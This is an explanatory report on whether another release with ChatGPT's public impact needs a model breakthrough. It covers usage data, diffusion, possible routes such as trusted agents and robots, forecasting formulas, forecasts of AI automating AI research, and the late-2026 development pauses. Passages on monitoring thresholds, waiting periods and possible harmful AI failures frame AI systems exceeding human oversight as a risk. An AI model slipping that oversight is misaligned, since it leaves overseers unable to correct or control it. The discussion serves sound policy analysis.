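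But most people did not use every new model. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that almost a year after reasoning models appeared in ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. GPT-5 then began choosing automatically when to reason at length, and use rose sharply. For people who had never tried a reasoning model, GPT-5 should have felt like a large jump. Its cool reception suggests that small steps between models were not the main problem.

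A better explanation is that people mostly ask for things the older models already did well enough. The best evidence is a 2025 usage study by Chatterji and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. The researchers took one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations, and separately sampled 1.58 million messages from about 130,000 users. Software removed personal details and a language model sorted the messages into categories, so no researcher read them.

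Guidance, writing and information-seeking made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT use in the study, and many requests were modest. In about two-thirds of the writing messages, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or otherwise rework text they had supplied. Only 4.2% of all messages concerned computer programming, where models were improving fastest. Daily messages rose from 451 million in June 2024 to 2.6 billion a year later, and the share unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73%. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that the same three topics were still the leading uses.

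People could easily fail to notice a better model. In July 2025, 700 million users sent ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. Suppose it already answered 95% of these well, and a new model halved the failures. The average user would then get one better answer roughly every eleven days. A programmer whose agent takes hundreds of steps a day would notice the same improvement within hours. In July 2026 the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick called OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models the only choices for "any work where better intelligence matters" (quoted in Platformer's *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*), but much of what people ask a chatbot is not work of that kind.

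The usage study can't prove this explanation, because it classifies messages by topic, not difficulty. People may also avoid asking for things they expect ChatGPT to do badly, so their requests may partly reflect the model's limits. The study excludes business accounts and users who gave their age as under 18. *Signals individual data*, a later OpenAI dataset with similar coverage, also leaves out Codex, and OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical uses.

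New features can still change users' habits quickly. After OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026, the share of messages about images and other media rose to 7.8%, and to more than 10% in Brazil and Colombia. Ordinary users seem to notice progress much more when it lets them make something new than when it helps with problems they don't have.

### Who gets the strongest models

ChatGPT was free to everyone on its first day, but Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-4o's image function reached most people late or not at all. When access is delayed, people already know what a system can do by the time they can try it.

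Cost is one reason for the delay. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), noted that at least 90% of ChatGPT's users don't pay. He sees OpenAI's move into advertising partly as a way to fund those users' access to the most powerful models. Free users would wait a little over three years for a model that costs 100 times what a free service can afford if costs fell fourfold a year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues treat as a minimum. The wait would be about 15 months if costs fell 40-fold a year, the rate that OpenAI considers reasonable for recent years.

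Delays can also let unfamiliar abilities accumulate, as they had at OpenAI by 2022. A company that suddenly made a much stronger model free could surprise hundreds of millions of people without inventing anything. DeepSeek did something like this with R1, though investors reacted more strongly than the public.

A better interface can also bring an existing ability to more people, as GPT-5's did with reasoning. Results can even improve without any change to the model itself. Benaich cites a controlled study of GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, in which researchers changed only the tools, background information and feedback it received. Its success rate on 100 programming tasks rose from 52.5% to 65.5%.

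Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Kantrowitz (2026) that having a leading model "doesn't mean you win" without a good product, distribution and consumer experience. This view suits Meta, whose apps reach billions of people. But Meta AI had that distribution and still made little impression, so distribution isn't enough either.

### Are users now the bottleneck?

OpenAI and Microsoft go further and argue that the models can already do more than people use them for. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called this a "model overhang", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Nadella argues AI's real problem isn't capability*. Fidji Simo, then a senior OpenAI executive, made a similar argument, according to The Decoder's *AI industry finds its 2026 narrative*. She said OpenAI would turn ChatGPT into a "super assistant" that remembers a user's goals and offers help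 unprompted.

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) tries to measure the gap by counting reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while it works towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same $20-a-month plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. OpenAI's employees averaged 15 times as many. Even among active users at companies that paid for ChatGPT Enterprise, 14% had never used reasoning and 19% had never used data analysis.

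These figures show that people use ChatGPT very differently, but not that the typical user is missing much. Heavy users of almost any service use it far more than the median user does, and someone who wants a recipe has no reason to use more tokens. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* objects that OpenAI equates reasoning with productivity, and that OpenAI would gain most from the extra use. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose jobs suit these features would probably use them more and save more time.

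Evans thinks talk of a "capability gap" is a way to avoid admitting that OpenAI lacks a product with a clear purpose for most people. He argues that if someone can't think of anything to do with ChatGPT on an average day, it hasn't changed their life. The evidence on daily use is mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that nearly 90% of generative AI users use it every week but only a quarter use it every day, while Pew's figures imply that about half of chatbot users use one daily.

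Both sides think existing models could do more for people than they do now. If OpenAI is right, a better product or more training for users could close that gap, and the next ChatGPT moment might need no advance in the model. But the models' own limitations explain part of the gap. Naam found that they handled much shorter research tasks inside OpenAI and Google than their test scores implied, even though the users there were experienced.

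### Is diffusion slower than invention?

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the gap to how technologies spread. In a set of slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. First, researchers develop a method, such as the language model. Companies then build products with it, such as an AI code editor. Early users learn what the product is good for, perhaps by making simple apps, and finally people and institutions reorganize around it. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, gives the example of a legal research tool. A company can build one from a new model fairly quickly, but it still has to persuade law firms to adopt it.

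Narayanan and Kapoor argue that better models cannot remove the delays in the later stages. American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. In an American Medical Association survey, the share of doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Executives surveyed in seven countries in mid-2026 expected that, on balance, only 4% of firms would start using AI within three years, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab.

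People usually reply that AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies. Chatterji and colleagues say that ChatGPT's global spread "has no precedent", since about 10% of the world's adults used it within three years. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) argues that ChatGPT avoided the slow rollout of most business software because people began using it at home and then took it to work. Over a quarter of American workers now use it in their jobs.

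Narayanan and Kapoor answer that having access to a technology, or trying it, is only the beginning of diffusion. They also raise fair objections to a popular chart that compares ChatGPT's first two months with the early growth of other services: social networks start slowly because they are useless until one's friends join, Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix charged a subscription fee. They were also right for a while that ChatGPT's growth had slowed once it ran out of curious early users, but its weekly users quadrupled between August 2024 and October 2025.

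Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. ChatGPT reached people unusually fast, but many of its users have changed little about how they live or work. The early stages of adoption matter most for a second ChatGPT moment. Google declared its "code red" and New York City's public schools blocked the site within weeks, long before most institutions had changed how they worked. Slow diffusion could therefore delay a new system's economic effects without preventing a sudden public reaction.

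### Five routes to a second event

The obstacles differ a good deal from one kind of event to another:

| Route | Main obstacle | Need for a new method |
|---|---|---|
| An agent that people trust with whole tasks | Reliability, then permission | Possible |
| A household robot | Reliability and cost | Likely, at least in training |
| A scientific or medical result | Permission, through clinical trials | Unlikely for some results |
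| Visible job losses | Reliability and slow change within firms | Unlikely for some jobs |
| A serious accident | Safeguards | None |

**A trusted agent** is the closest successor to ChatGPT, because a company could again release it to everyone through software they already have. Zhang and colleagues explain that early agents were fragile because a failed command or a missed piece of information could ruin everything that followed. Newer systems keep files, logs and reusable procedures, and check their results, so they can recover from more of their mistakes. These engineering improvements may be enough for a release with ChatGPT's impact, without a breakthrough in the model.

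How reliable an agent must be depends on the task. Delegating makes sense if:

T > C + p × H

T is the time the task would take by hand, C is the time it takes to check the agent's work, p is the chance of a serious mistake that the check misses, and H is the harm from that mistake, measured in hours. Suppose that booking a trip takes two hours, checking the booking takes 15 minutes, and a serious mistake is as bad as losing 35 hours. The agent is worth using only if p is below 5%. If free cancellation reduces the harm to seven hours, p can be as high as 25%. A company can therefore make an agent worth using by making its mistakes easier to undo, even if the model doesn't improve.

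That works for travel but not for a wrong payment to a stranger or a deleted archive. Users and their banks would also have to let the agent act. According to a commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan said he would change his views significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. Coding agents had tens of millions of users by then, but they are a long way from handling most people's personal affairs.

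**A household robot.** The case for a new method is strongest here, because robots have no source of training data as large as the web's text and still struggle in unfamiliar places. Benaich thinks robotics is approaching its "GPT-2 moment". GPT-2 was promising but not yet very useful. He cites S1, a model from the robotics company Skild that can attempt an unfamiliar task after seeing a video of someone doing it. In Skild's tests, S1 with 100,000 hours of pretraining data scored 66% on a measure of success across the steps of a task, compared with 9% for a version that received written instructions. If that result holds elsewhere, more data and a better training recipe may be enough to make a new method unnecessary. However, Skild chose the measure, and Benaich invests in robotics companies.

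Even an excellent robot could not spread as quickly as a website. If manufacturers doubled their output of humanoid robots every year from the 18,000 they shipped in 2025, the total number shipped would not pass 100 million until 2037. A convincing demonstration could still draw enormous attention long before then, as AlphaGo did.

**A scientific or medical result.** AI has already produced major results without a public reaction on this scale. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, earned two of its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but few people outside biology had any use for it. The reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is even harder to explain to most people. Anyone would understand the importance of a cure for a common cancer, but regulators would require clinical trials, which usually take years. The public might then credit the drug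 instead of the model that helped find it. The trials would take just as long if the model used a new architecture.

**Visible job losses.** Existing models could probably replace some workers whose output is easy to check. But most of the ChatGPT use that Chatterji and colleagues recorded helps people with tasks and decisions rather than replacing anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI often speeds up a part of the job that wasn't the bottleneck. Firms would have to reorganize first, so losses would probably build up over months or years. If one large employer dismissed thousands of people and cited AI as the reason, public opinion could change suddenly, though the employer might have planned the cuts anyway.

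**A serious accident** could happen with systems that already exist. In October 2023 a driverless taxi from General Motors' Cruise division dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The car represented no new leap in AI, but the accident led California to suspend Cruise's permits within weeks and GM to abandon the service the following year. OpenAI's Hugging Face incident in 2026 had wider effects on the industry, though it injured nobody. An AI failure that killed many people or shut down a country's hospitals would probably match ChatGPT's effect on news coverage, public opinion and government action. It would not match ChatGPT's effect on adoption, and the system involved might never have been released to the public.

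### Is a breakthrough necessary or sufficient?

A breakthrough is not sufficient, since the public barely noticed either the transformer or o1 when it first appeared.

The evidence that a breakthrough is unnecessary is good but less decisive. ChatGPT, the only clear example of an impact this large, used methods that specialists already knew. Since then, new functions, lower prices and simpler interfaces have changed what people use or what investors believe without any new principle in the model. None of these changes has matched ChatGPT's effect on all five measures of public impact. People may now be so used to chatbots that only something very unfamiliar would surprise them.

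Most of the hopeful routes require a system to become good enough for some purpose people care about. Narayanan and Kapoor call such capability thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient" for large effects. This supports a modest version of the capability premise but gives less support to the breakthrough premise, because a company can reach a threshold by scaling a model, refining it, giving it better tools or making its mistakes easier to reverse.

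A breakthrough in the model is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient in general, though a particular product may need one. The household robot is the most likely to. Whether a trusted agent does depends on how much further ordinary improvements can reduce the rate of serious mistakes, and on how many of those mistakes companies can make reversible.

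## When do forecasters expect the next major step?

Hardly anyone has published a forecast of when a release will next match ChatGPT's public impact. Forecasters have mostly predicted other developments, such as a new method, human-level AI or the automation of AI research. Their dates range from 2027 to mid-century, partly because the forecasts cover different developments.

### Waiting times

The simplest method uses only the time since the last breakthrough. The blogger Scott Alexander applied it in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He argues that even if human-level AI needs a new "paradigm", that paradigm could come soon, in response to people who think human-level AI must be far away because it needs one. He relies on Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has.

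Suppose people have already waited a years for the next breakthrough, the whole wait will last T years, and today is a random point in it. The fraction a/T is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The breakthrough comes within the next t years if T is no more than a + t, which means that a/T is at least a/(a + t). The chance of that is:

P(arrival within t) = 1 − a/(a + t) = t/(a + t)

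Alexander counts nine years since the transformer, which gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years (3/12) and a 50% chance within nine (9/18). He dates deep learning to 2010, so the wait for an equally large advance is 16 years so far, and the chance of one reaches 25% after about five more. The last column of the table applies the formula to ChatGPT's public impact, only as an illustration.

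| Years from now | As large as the transformer (a = 9) | As large as deep learning (a = 16) | Illustration: ChatGPT's impact (a = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% | 20% |
| 3 | 25% | 16% | 43% |
| 5 | 36% | 24% | 56% |
| 9 | 50% | 36% | 69% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% | 80% |

The formula is unreliable just after an event. It assumes that today is a random point in the wait for the next one, which is false when people start asking the question because an event has just happened. On 30 December 2022, a month after ChatGPT's launch, it would have given a 50% chance of another release with ChatGPT's impact by the end of January. A year after the launch, it gave a 75% chance of one within three years. None came, but the formula implied a 25% chance of that, so this is only mild evidence against the method.

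The result also depends on which event the count starts from. Alexander's list of landmarks includes RLHF and chatbots in 2022 and reasoning models in 2024. Someone who thinks the next step need only be as large as reasoning models would count from 2024 and get a median wait of two years instead of nine.

Another weakness is that the formula uses a single past event. If breakthroughs arrive at random, at a constant but unknown rate, the same reasoning can take in several:

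P(arrival within t) = 1 − (S/(S + t))^n

Here n is the number of past breakthroughs and S is the number of years since the earliest one. With n = 1, the formula is Lindy's law. If the three largest steps were the perceptron (1957), deep learning (2010) and the transformer (2017), then n = 3 and S = 69. The chance of another breakthrough is then 12% within three years and 31% within nine, about half of Alexander's figures, and the median wait is 18 years.

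The rate has probably not been constant. Far more people work on AI now than in 1957, and Alexander expects AI systems to add to that workforce, so he treats the Lindy's law estimate as an upper bound on the wait. He also expects new ideas to reach full use sooner, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and companies now have the computing power.

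Alexander suggests that a new paradigm will appear roughly when it is needed. Companies have little reason to risk an unproven method while language models keep improving. If scaling stops working, he expects a few months of confusion while they try existing ideas, and then progress at the old rate. That may be too optimistic, because the LSTM experiments suggest that an important method can look unimpressive until someone tests it at scale. Searching through the old ideas could therefore be slow and expensive.

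### Extrapolating trends

Unlike Lindy's law, trend extrapolation uses current evidence. The forecaster picks a measure that has grown steadily, chooses a level that would count as the milestone and calculates when the trend will reach it. METR's time horizon shows how much the answer depends on the assumed rate. At an 80% success rate, the best model's horizon was about four hours in early 2026. A working year of 2,000 hours is 500 times as long, or about nine doublings away. The horizon would reach that length in late 2028 if it doubled every three and a half months, but not until about mid-2031 if it doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated.

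The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, adds a feedback loop to this kind of calculation. In its models, better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI sooner. In April 2025 the group published a scenario in which coding agents trigger extremely rapid progress in 2027 and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives by early 2028 (summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*). Its December 2025 model moved the typical date for superintelligence to July 2034 and put largely autonomous programming in May 2031. According to 一色's *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, the new model gave more weight to physical limits such as electricity, data centres and chips.

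The group changed its forecasts again in November 2026. All its forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that can take over AI research completely, in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, previously gave a median of around 2030 for the AI researcher, as quoted in thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time*.

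The biggest reason for the change was METR's report on Anthropic, which found that progress there had roughly doubled in speed. METR thought the speed-up could be between 1.3 and 3 times, and attributed roughly 80% of it to the use of AI in research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

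A single report is weak evidence for moving a forecast by three years, especially since Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found useful from it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's reservations. The capability index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major shortage of computing power, data or better algorithms that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about this several times and has no confidence in the conclusion.

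Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the news should have surprised nobody, but he still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. Naam is much more sceptical. He calculates that the original AI 2027 scenario expected AI inside companies to handle research tasks more than a hundred times longer than it now can. If task length kept doubling every three and a half months, this gap of about seven doublings would mean a delay of only two years. But Naam finds that success on real tasks at OpenAI grew far more slowly than this between June and October.

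### AI as a source of breakthroughs

If AI systems can discover new methods, the time human researchers took between past breakthroughs may be a poor guide to when the next will come. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that AI could start making such discoveries suddenly, as it did with the mathematics results of 2026. According to The Free Press Journal, he writes that researchers have often overlooked simple ideas in deep learning for years, so a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could begin "as soon as 2027".

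One weakness of the comparison with mathematics is that a computer can check a proof quickly, but an idea for pretraining can only be checked by training models with it, perhaps very large ones. An AI system that produced a thousand good research ideas a day would still have to choose which to test. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project treat skill at choosing, or "research taste", as the main thing people still contribute.

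So far, AI seems to have sped up research without making the most important discoveries. METR found that Anthropic's researchers used AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, according to METR, AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR also considered whether a large research breakthrough explained the acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why the faster pace had lasted.

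AI assistance may matter even if it doesn't produce a breakthrough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that advances which look like scientific leaps from outside often come down to dull technical details, and that the hardest parts tend to involve software and speed (The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline*). Coding agents are good at this kind of work. If Pachocki is also right, a company that needed a new idea might not wait long for one, and knowing that the next ChatGPT moment requires a breakthrough would be little help in predicting its date.

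### What developers expect

OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is making strong progress towards one, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because a company may choose an ambitious date to motivate its staff or attract investors.

Pachocki also expects new "transformative" abilities when models' log-perplexity falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be and says OpenAI may not be testing for them. OpenAI's best internal model was at about 0.73 in November 2026. At the 2026 rate of decline, 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two months and 0.68 in about four. At the average rate from GPT-4 to that internal model, about 0.05 a year, it would take about seven and 12 months. Even if he is right, the new abilities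 could resemble the 2026 advances in mathematics, which specialists noticed far more than the public did.

Amodei has made one of the few forecasts of AI's effects on society that give a date. In mid-2025 he thought AI could cure cancer but also put most of the world's people out of work. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), citing a Bloomberg interview, reports that he believed change on this scale could come as early as 2026 and would almost certainly come before 2030. No such change had happened by late 2026, but he had given that year only as the earliest possibility.

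Altman expects technology to look very different by the end of 2027, a forecast too vague to score. On 1 December 2026 he told an Amazon conference that OpenAI was preparing a new generation of models and that start-ups could now do in an afternoon what once took years (聯合新聞網's *ChatGPT滿4週年 阿特曼：2027年AI將迎新文藝復興* (2026)). The day before, he had returned to three predictions he made when ChatGPT launched: assistants that talk, then tools that carry out tasks, then systems that discover new knowledge. He said he did not know how to write such predictions for the next four years (凤凰网's *ChatGPT四周年，奥特曼急踩超级智能刹车* (2026)).

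### Panels and prediction sites

Large groups of experts generally expect human-level AI much later. AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. In the previous year's survey, conducted before ChatGPT's release, that date was 2060. When AI Impacts asked the 2023 group about the full automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2116. Part of the gap may exist because employers won't immediately adopt everything that is possible, but a 69-year difference suggests that the answers also depend heavily on how the question is worded.

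The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median forecast among superforecasters, who have unusually good records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

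In late July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from volunteers, expected much earlier dates: August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The first milestone mostly requires one system to pass a set of older tests, including a video game. The second also requires it to assemble a detailed model car with robotic hands, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date even if AI had already transformed office work.

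| Source | Event forecast | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten | A method as important as the transformer | 25% within three years, 50% within nine |
| AI Futures Project | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 |
| Pachocki | Many fundamental advances in pretraining | As soon as 2027 |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 (target) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general" AI; the first general AI system | August 2028; October 2032 |
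| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AGI, by a demanding definition | 2050 for experts, if before 2100 |
| Amodei | Massive social change | From 2026, almost certainly before 2030 |

Only Amodei's forecast directly concerns life outside the AI field, and he predicted economic upheaval rather than the response to a release. ChatGPT met none of the definitions in the table, and a company could automate its research in 2027 without the public noticing for months.

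### How earlier forecasts turned out

Sceptics have a mixed record. In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were reasons to think the technology behind GPT-4 had reached a plateau, though he said he could be wrong. His forecast was a good one for pretraining at OpenAI for about two years, but reasoning models proved him wrong about the technology as a whole.

In November 2024 The Decoder wrote that language models had made no major leap since GPT-4, but this was out of date almost immediately, as OpenAI had released o1 two months earlier. A year later, *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, examined why companies had stopped making pretraining runs much larger. It reported that researchers at Epoch AI attributed this to a shortage of chips and cheaper ways to improve models, and expected the trend to resume with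 GPT-6. Pretraining did improve sharply in 2026, which supports the view that scaling had only paused. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used, so the forecast about GPT-6 remains unconfirmed.

Those who promised a great deal from GPT-5 correctly predicted how capable it would be but misjudged how the public would react. Altman said in 2024 that GPT-5 would be much smarter than GPT-4, and it was. At the launch he compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* emphasized that it was more useful for "real-world queries". But users compared it with models more recent than GPT-4.

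Forecasting contests with fixed questions are better evidence than single forecasts by famous people, because the most memorable of those tend to be the ones that failed. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict AI scores on several tests for June 2022. They expected 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual score was 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, a broad exam, and DeepMind's Chinchilla reached 67.5%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025.

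Even OpenAI has underestimated progress on research problems. In November 2025, it expected AI to make small discoveries in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028 (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). The mathematics results of late 2026 look like more than small discoveries, if they hold up.

Kokotajlo's record is better than most. In 2021 he wrote a forecast of the next five years that anticipated much of what happened, including the spread of chatbots. Alexander praises the forecast, though he volunteered on AI 2027. He lists a few errors, such as a wave of AI propaganda that never came and American chip restrictions that arrived about two years earlier than Kokotajlo expected.

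This record is a reason to move the expert panels' dates earlier, at least for anything a test can measure. It is a much weaker reason to expect another release with ChatGPT's public impact soon, because no release matched that impact during the years when forecasters underestimated AI's mathematics scores.

### Pauses and limits

Most forecasts assume that companies will develop AI as fast as they can, which was no longer a safe assumption by late 2026. That September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluating its most capable models, which it said in *People must remain in control of the future* came "at a real competitive cost".

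That statement, published on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, proposes capping how much smarter than people superintelligence can be, and raising the cap as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would also have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity and other tests. It wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models, but has not said where that threshold should be. Altman named monitoring and alignment as the near-term limits on progress in a post reproduced by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

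Anthropic announced its own delay the same day, moving pretraining of its next major model from November to January. It will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

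Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying the training run will set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods in the meantime.

A waiting period would have a larger effect. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would stop companies from using a much stronger model to improve later models for its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. Lifland's estimates of the median delay are:

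| Measure | AI that takes over AI research | AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The AI Futures Project calculated these figures with its own model, assuming that the waiting period applies throughout the acceleration. If AI contributes less to research than the group believes, keeping it out of research will cause less delay.

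None of these measures would delay the public impact of a release by a fixed amount. A waiting period on internal research would still let a company sell the model to customers. If a government could block commercial releases, as Amodei also proposes, it might keep a product from the public indefinitely. Once the block ended, the next product people could try might include several years of progress, and that larger jump could make a second ChatGPT moment more likely.

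### A question forecasters could settle

A useful forecast of public impact needs a deadline and results that anyone can check. A possible version is:

*Will an AI product released to the public between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 meet at least four of the following five thresholds within six months of its release?*

| Measure | Threshold | ChatGPT's result |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 14% of US adults have used it | 14% after three and a half months |
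| Search interest | An average of 100,000 views a day for its English Wikipedia article | 100,000–400,000 on a typical day in early 2023 |
| News coverage | 420 articles a month that mention it on the 18 news sites in the Ryazanov study | Very roughly 420–630 |
| Surveys | 58% of US adults have heard of it | 58% after three and a half months |
| Decisions | Public bodies in two countries make binding decisions that name it | New York's schools and Italy's data protection regulator blocked it |

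The thresholds use absolute numbers because sites now publish so much AI news that a sixfold rise is hardly possible. Both survey measures would count only random-sample polls that ask about the product by name. A new function in an existing app would qualify if pollsters asked about that function separately. Requiring four measures allows for one missing result while ruling out products like Threads.

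Claude Mythos Preview would not count as a release with ChatGPT's public impact because the public could not use it. DeepSeek-R1 might come closest among past releases. Italy blocked its app and several other governments banned it from official devices, but only 43% of US voters had heard of it after three and a half weeks. No comparable survey shows how many adults used it.

With ChatGPT as the only past event, Lindy's law gives a little over a 40% chance of another such release within the question's three years. That starting estimate is probably too high, because a new product would have to become familiar to most adults within six months to meet the thresholds, and chatbots have already made AI much less novel. The pace of progress in 2026 is a reason for a higher estimate than the last four years alone would suggest.

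A second question could test whether a breakthrough was needed. If a product met the thresholds, a panel of researchers chosen in advance would read the developer's technical account and judge whether previous methods, with more computing power and data, could have produced the same abilities. The panel would need to be able to answer "unknown", because companies increasingly keep such details secret.
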